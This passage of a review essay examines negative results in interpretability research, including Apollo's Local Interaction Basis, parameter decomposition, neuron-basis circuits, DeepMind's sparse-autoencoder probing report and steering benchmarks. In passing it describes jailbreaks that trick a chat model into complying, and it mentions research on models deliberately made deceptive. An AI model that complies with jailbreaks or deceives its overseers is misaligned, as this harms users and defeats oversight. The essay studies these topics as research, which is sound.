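The first test was close to that example, a toy network that stores five features in two dimensions. The method found all five. The weights it assigned to each feature pointed almost exactly the right way, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were about 11% too small. It also largely separated 100 functions that a network computed with only 50 neurons, and did so again, less cleanly, when the neurons were split between two layers. All of these networks were toys, and the method took too much compute to use on real models and often needed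 extensive tuning. It also ranked components by their gradients, and the team listed saturated softmaxes among the known causes of error in such rankings, so the commenter's worry about LIB applied to its successor too.

In April 2025, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey published a second method in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. They started from the same singular learning theory as LIB and reasoned that if a network has many idle directions over all its training data, it should have even more over any part of that data. Their method measures how the difference between the network's outputs for one input and another random input depends on the weights, then tries to reconstruct that gradient from a few directions in parameter space. Unlike LIB, it doesn't use a single ranking of directions for all inputs. Unlike the January method, it doesn't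 require the directions to add up to the network's weights.

The method recovered the expected parts of several toy networks. Chrisman and colleagues also applied it to one attention block of an 8-million-parameter TinyStories model. With 100 directions, the reconstruction error was 40%, but many of the directions looked meaningful. One mattered most after "Once upon", where the next word is "a", and another after "Thank", where it is "you". Chrisman and colleagues described these results as preliminary, and the ten directions they highlighted were their favourites. Like LIB, the method still relies on derivatives at the trained weights, a limitation they thought might not be easy to remove.

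### A whole language model in pieces

By 2026 Bushnaq, Sharkey and Dan Braun, LIB's lead engineer, were at Goodfire, an interpretability company. There Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They left out the tables that convert tokens to and from activations, which left 28 million parameters to decompose, about a third of the corresponding figure for GPT2-small.

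Adversarial parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, which each read one direction and write one direction. A second network predicts which subcomponents matter at each position in a text. Training then turns the supposedly unimportant ones down by varying amounts and searches for the combination that damages the output most. If the damage is large, either the subcomponents or the predictions have to change.

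The method keeps the principle that parts without effect should be removable, and the paper introducing it compares it to the singular value decomposition, which LIB also used. But it allows more subcomponents than the rank of the matrix, so that it can handle superposition. It also judges a subcomponent's importance by removing it, whereas LIB relied on small changes, so a flat gradient can't by itself make a subcomponent look unimportant.

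The result was about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one position. Many had a recognisable role, such as responding to the word "it" or to conjunctions like "and" and "but". The team also had a way to score how interpretable the subcomponents were, which the LIB paper lacked. A language model saw several texts that activated a subcomponent and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. After the team discarded very small importance values, the subcomponents scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders, which are relatives of SAEs that imitate what a layer does. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* reports that when the researchers rewrote the output of a subcomponent that recognises the eyes of emoticons, the model completed emoticons with a shocked face.

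The decomposition is far from exact. When the team kept only the subcomponents rated as important, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff, which is more than twice the increase allowed in the LIB test. The decomposition held up moderately well against 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations but collapsed by 160. It gave a better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders when each method used its usual training objective, but it had no clear lead when the objectives matched.

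Under a forum post also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a reader asked whether the method depends on each subcomponent being active on only a few tokens. The respondent pointed to two subcomponents that direct attention to the previous token and are active on almost every token, but conceded that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if all of them were always active.

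This success makes the superposition diagnosis more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the method changed several things at once: it works on weights, estimates importance separately for each input, and allows an overcomplete set. The model's 24 matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432, well above the 10,000 subcomponents in use, so the number of subcomponents alone isn't evidence of superposition. There could still be superposition, because many of the matrices read from the same 768-dimensional stream.

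### Sparse circuits in ordinary neurons

A result from another group seems to count against the diagnosis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a language model's neurons can give circuits as sparse as those built from SAE features. If so, an ordinary basis works without even being rotated.

They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundred times the size of GPT2-small, on sentences where the verb must agree with the subject, such as "The parents are". They ranked the model's parts by their effect on the choice of verb, kept the top ones and replaced the rest with their average activations. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct form. In a second task, on state capitals, they traced the answer "Austin" through neurons for Dallas and for Texas. Suppressing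 the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

Earlier comparisons had mostly looked at the output of an MLP block, after it has been projected back into the residual stream. Arora and colleagues looked at the neurons just before that projection, which made their circuits about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients, the method LIB uses for its edges, with another way of assigning credit closed the remaining gap with SAEs. Some of the density in LIB's graphs may therefore have come from how the LIB team measured the edges. That could not explain why LIB barely beat PCA, since the edges were measured the same way for both bases.

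The location matters more for the diagnosis. LIB's layers in GPT2-small were before and after each MLP block, never at the neurons inside it. A typical block has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. In the model that Goodfire decomposed, each block has 3,072 neurons and the stream has 768 dimensions. The neurons are an ordinary basis for the inside of the block, but the directions they write into the stream are overcomplete, like the three arrows in the plane. This fits the finding that circuits are much larger in the block's output, where the LIB team suspected superposition.

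Moving LIB inside the block would not have made it work, because the projection can pass on at most 768 independent directions. LIB would discard the rest as idle and lose the neurons as separate units. Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons work well because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which gives those axes a special status. LIB uses only averages of activations and derivatives, so it cannot favour such axes. The neuron result is therefore compatible with superposition in the residual stream, but it weakens the broader conclusion that an ordinary basis can't work anywhere in a language model. It doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because a circuit can be small on a given task even if its neurons have other functions elsewhere. Arora and colleagues also acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

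## How Apollo reported the failure, and how the field treats negative results

Bushnaq and colleagues reported the failure on language models in the abstract of the LIB paper. They wrote that LIB brought no substantial improvement in interpretability or sparsity on these models, and that in its current form it "is not applicable to large language models". The paper's title doesn't mention the failure and describes what the team had hoped to identify, "computationally-relevant and sparsely interacting features".

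The paper also lets readers check the result. The authors label their clearest graph, from one of the five modular addition networks, as cherry-picked, and print the graphs for all five in an appendix, along with the PCA versions. They released the code and posted visualisations of randomly chosen LIB and PCA features from every layer of GPT2-small, so readers who suspect that "Hawk" and "cos" were unlucky examples can look at others. They also name the assumption they blame, that features form an ordinary basis, although they had chosen to rely on it.

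They are less careful in summing up the toy models. In the conclusion, they write that LIB "produces more interpretable and more sparsely-interacting representations on toy models" than PCA does. But the list of findings at the start of the results section describes LIB features as "about as interpretable as PCA features", citing the modular addition experiments. On CIFAR-10, the animal-or-vehicle direction gives the stronger claim some support. On modular addition, neither the interpretability claim nor the sparsity claim is well supported.

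This affects how a reader explains the main failure, though it doesn't hide it. If LIB had clearly beaten PCA on both toy tasks, the obvious candidate would be something peculiar to language models, such as superposition. The actual toy results make it more plausible that the method was never very good at separating features.

The forum post is blunter about language models than the paper. In the post, Apollo Research wrote that sparsity increased "only slightly" on TinyStories-1M and "not at all" on GPT2-small. According to the paper's list of findings, LIB is sparser than PCA in most layers of the language models, but according to its conclusion, this is true of some layers. LIB's measured advantage on GPT2-small was small and noisy, so "not at all" is a little too harsh. The post also reports no interpretable features, omitting the four that track position.

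### What went wrong in the work itself

The paper attributes the failure to an assumption about language models. In its one-year update of 29 May 2024, nine days after the announcement, Apollo Research (2024) described mistakes in how it had run the project.

One was that the team tried to scale LIB to large models before it was sure enough of the toy results. This fits the paper's list of contributions, which includes an analysis by Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, of earlier versions of LIB on GPT2-small and two small networks. The final toy results showed that LIB didn't reliably give cleaner features on modular addition. If the team had established this first, it would have had less reason to expect cleaner features in GPT2-small.

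Another was secrecy. In a hiring post from August 2023, Apollo Research wrote that it was pursuing a new approach to mechanistic interpretability that it was "not yet publicly discussing due to potential infohazard concerns", meaning that the information might do harm if it spread. The post doesn't name the approach, but it lists Bushnaq and Dan Braun as leading the interpretability work. It also describes Apollo as "not bottlenecked by ideas" and ready to scale up with more people. According to the update, Apollo worried that published research might help others build more capable AI, so it shared none of its interpretability work for six months. Losing outside feedback did more harm than Apollo had expected, but it was still unsure whether the decision had been wrong given what it knew at the time.

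The update gives no example of feedback that would have helped, but the discussion under the LIB announcement suggests one. The commenter who raised the problem of saturated softmaxes had considered a similar approach and dropped it because of them. Bushnaq had an answer, so the objection might not have changed the project, but the team could have heard it a year earlier.

Apollo also thought it had taken on too much at once by trying to develop a new framework and a technique based on it, from scratch, in about nine months. This made it hard to verify the parts separately, and the team waited longer than expected to learn whether the whole worked. Apollo had no official advisers during its first nine months, only informal conversations with experts. It had appointed three by April 2024, a month before the LIB papers were published.

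Apollo is unusually frank in the update, considering that it was also asking for funding. The update is still Apollo's own account, and readers can't tell from it how much each mistake mattered. If the superposition diagnosis is right, better management would have produced the same negative result sooner.

### DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results on SAEs, which LIB had been an alternative to. They chose a forum post because they didn't consider the material a good fit for a paper. The team had used this format before, for a progress update that collected small investigations, replications and negative results that did not yet "meet our bar for a paper".

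Smith and colleagues tested whether features helped with a task that can be defined without mentioning interpretability, whereas the LIB team had asked whether features looked meaningful. The task was detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat model, Gemma 2 9B. Some of the requests came with jailbreaks, additions that trick a model into complying. Others contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capitals.

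The baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer. The SAE probes could use only one or a few SAE features. The team trained both kinds on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, which included jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. They expected the SAE probes to do better on this unfamiliar data, because a classifier limited to a few clean concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

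The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. Probes with a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features fit it and did well on new examples of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the score by 0.002 on familiar test data and by 0.048 on the unfamiliar data, so the SAE was discarding information that mattered for the task.

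SAEs did help find faults in the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison. This also helped the linear probe, and Smith and colleagues acknowledged that it slightly biased the comparison against SAEs.

The team then made basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though it kept SAEs as a tool, and turned to other work, including the study of models deliberately made deceptive. Smith and colleagues wrote that the probing result alone would not have justified the change, and that they also relied on other groups' negative results in probing, steering and unlearning (making a model forget something).

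Sam Marks, who had used SAEs to remove an unwanted cue from a classifier, thought the lesson drawn from the probes was wrong. He argued that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than an ordinary one. On this view, the experiment tested a general idea about classifiers, and its failure shows a limit of interpretability in a setting where there was little reason to expect interpretability to help.

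Neel Nanda, one of the report's authors, replied that many results had changed his mind, and that if the case for SAEs is practical, they should be useful for tasks people care about. He would have been content with a small gap, but a large one suggested to him that the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts. Marks later granted that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and accurate account of a model's computation should substantially revise their views.

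Marks is right that the comparison between probes can't show whether the SAE was bad or the hope for sparse classifiers was mistaken. Smith and colleagues admitted that they were no longer sure even an ideal SAE should win that comparison. The reconstruction test is harder to explain away, because an SAE that captured everything would have shown no loss on it.

The forum's moderators added the post to their curated list and praised it for reporting negative results together with a change of direction, and for judging the size of that change well. Other readers described the decision less exactly. On 15 May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) opened *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* by stating that Google DeepMind was "deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability". The title of DeepMind's post refers only to SAE research, and the team planned to continue with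 other work on model internals. Hendrycks and Hiscott later correctly describe the decision as one about SAEs, but they use the broader version to introduce their argument that the whole field deserves fewer resources.

By the end of the year, the broader version was closer to the truth. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now preferred to start from a practical problem, try the simplest method first and measure progress on a concrete task. The team thought it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by judging SAEs on how sparsely and accurately they reconstructed activations. After six months of this work, it had learned little about whether SAEs could lead to an interpretable representation of any activation.

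Under the new policy, Google DeepMind also aims to spend about two weeks on exploratory work before looking for a task that could validate it. Apollo had spent about nine months on LIB and its theory. A strict two-week limit would probably have ruled out a project that began with new mathematics, but Apollo could have run a test on modular addition early.

### Failures found by outsiders

Apollo and DeepMind were reporting on their own research programmes. Researchers outside those programmes have also tested the measures and claims behind SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on language models whose weights they had set at random, so the models had learned nothing. In many settings, the SAE features scored about as well as those from trained models, both on how accurately they reconstructed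 the activations and on how well another language model could explain the features.

A high score therefore doesn't prove that a method has found something the network learned, and Heap and colleagues recommend random networks as a routine control. An automatic score would have made the comparison between LIB and PCA less subjective, but researchers would have needed to run the same control before treating a good score as a success.

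A second case concerns steering, which means changing a model's activations so that it writes about a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared a dozen methods on 500 concepts. A language model rated each text from 0 to 2 for its use of the concept, its fluency and how well it followed the instruction. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894 on average. LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute, scored 0.615, a new method from the same paper scored 0.543, and SAEs scored 0.165.

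Wu and colleagues warned that poor labels were partly to blame. They took their concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE features, and these descriptions often miss a feature's broader meaning. If a label is wrong, turning up the feature won't produce the labeled concept, however good the SAE is.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) followed up on this. They labelled features by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. With these labels, SAEs came close to the LoRA score from *AxBench* on several topics, but still scored lower than prompting.

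The comparison with LoRA favors SAEs, because the LoRA score came from the original concepts. The new labels were simpler, and prompting also scored higher on them than on the originals. In a fairer comparison, between SAEs and prompting on the same labels, the gap in how well the text used the concept mostly closed. This is good evidence that wrong labels caused much of the original failure. Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a partial rebuttal, and the finding that prompting works better for steering still stands.

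### Whether to publish failures

The best argument for publishing negative results is that early positive ones are unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that SAEs at first looked promising for several tasks, such as detecting poor data, but that simple methods could do about as well. The researchers write in the forum post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results repeatedly misled them until they tried hard to find a strong baseline. If groups that stop at the promising stage publish and groups that go further don't, the literature will make a method look better than it is.

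According to the same post, "a rigorous negative is still an important contribution", and leading machine learning conferences accept such work. The paper by Kantamneni and colleagues appeared at ICML in 2025, and the one on random transformers at ICLR in 2026. Some workshops are dedicated to negative results, including "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" and the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP.

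Negative results are discouraging partly for personal reasons. The *Takeaways* post reports that its team had wanted SAEs to win and found the results disheartening. Negative results are also hard to interpret, because a method that fails at one task may suit another. Smith and colleagues found it unexpectedly difficult to decide how much theirs should change their minds. Readers can also treat a narrow failure as a verdict on a whole field, as happened with Smith and colleagues' post.

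There are reasonable arguments for not publishing some failures. A weak test can discourage people from pursuing a good idea, and anyone who read only the SAE score in *AxBench* might have given up on steering with SAEs before a better labelling method appeared. Failures are also common, and reading about them takes time, though short write-ups like DeepMind's and abstracts that state the outcome make this quicker. The most serious worry is that readers often can't tell whether the idea was wrong or the team executed it poorly. Apollo's one-year update shows that this worry is realistic, and also that readers can judge a failure better when the team describes its own mistakes.

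A negative result is most informative when the method had a fair chance to succeed. Apollo's tests gave LIB a reasonably fair chance. LIB found the animal-or-vehicle direction on CIFAR-10, so the implementation can work, and it had plenty of data on TinyStories-1M. The test on GPT2-small was weaker because it used far less data.

Beating PCA would have been a modest achievement, so the Local Interaction Basis's failure to clearly beat it is more informative than a failure against a stronger baseline would be. SAEs lost to linear probes and prompting, which are stronger baselines. A linear probe learns from labelled examples of what it must detect, and developers train chat models to follow prompts.

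The LIB work is weaker on setting a clear standard for success, because the team never specified how much LIB had to outperform PCA. This hardly matters for GPT2-small, where the improvement was too small to meet any sensible threshold. On TinyStories-1M, where LIB was consistently sparser, a threshold would have made the verdict depend less on the team's judgement.

Apollo's report is weakest in explaining why LIB failed. Apollo had developed the framework and the technique together, so the failure doesn't show which of LIB's assumptions was wrong.
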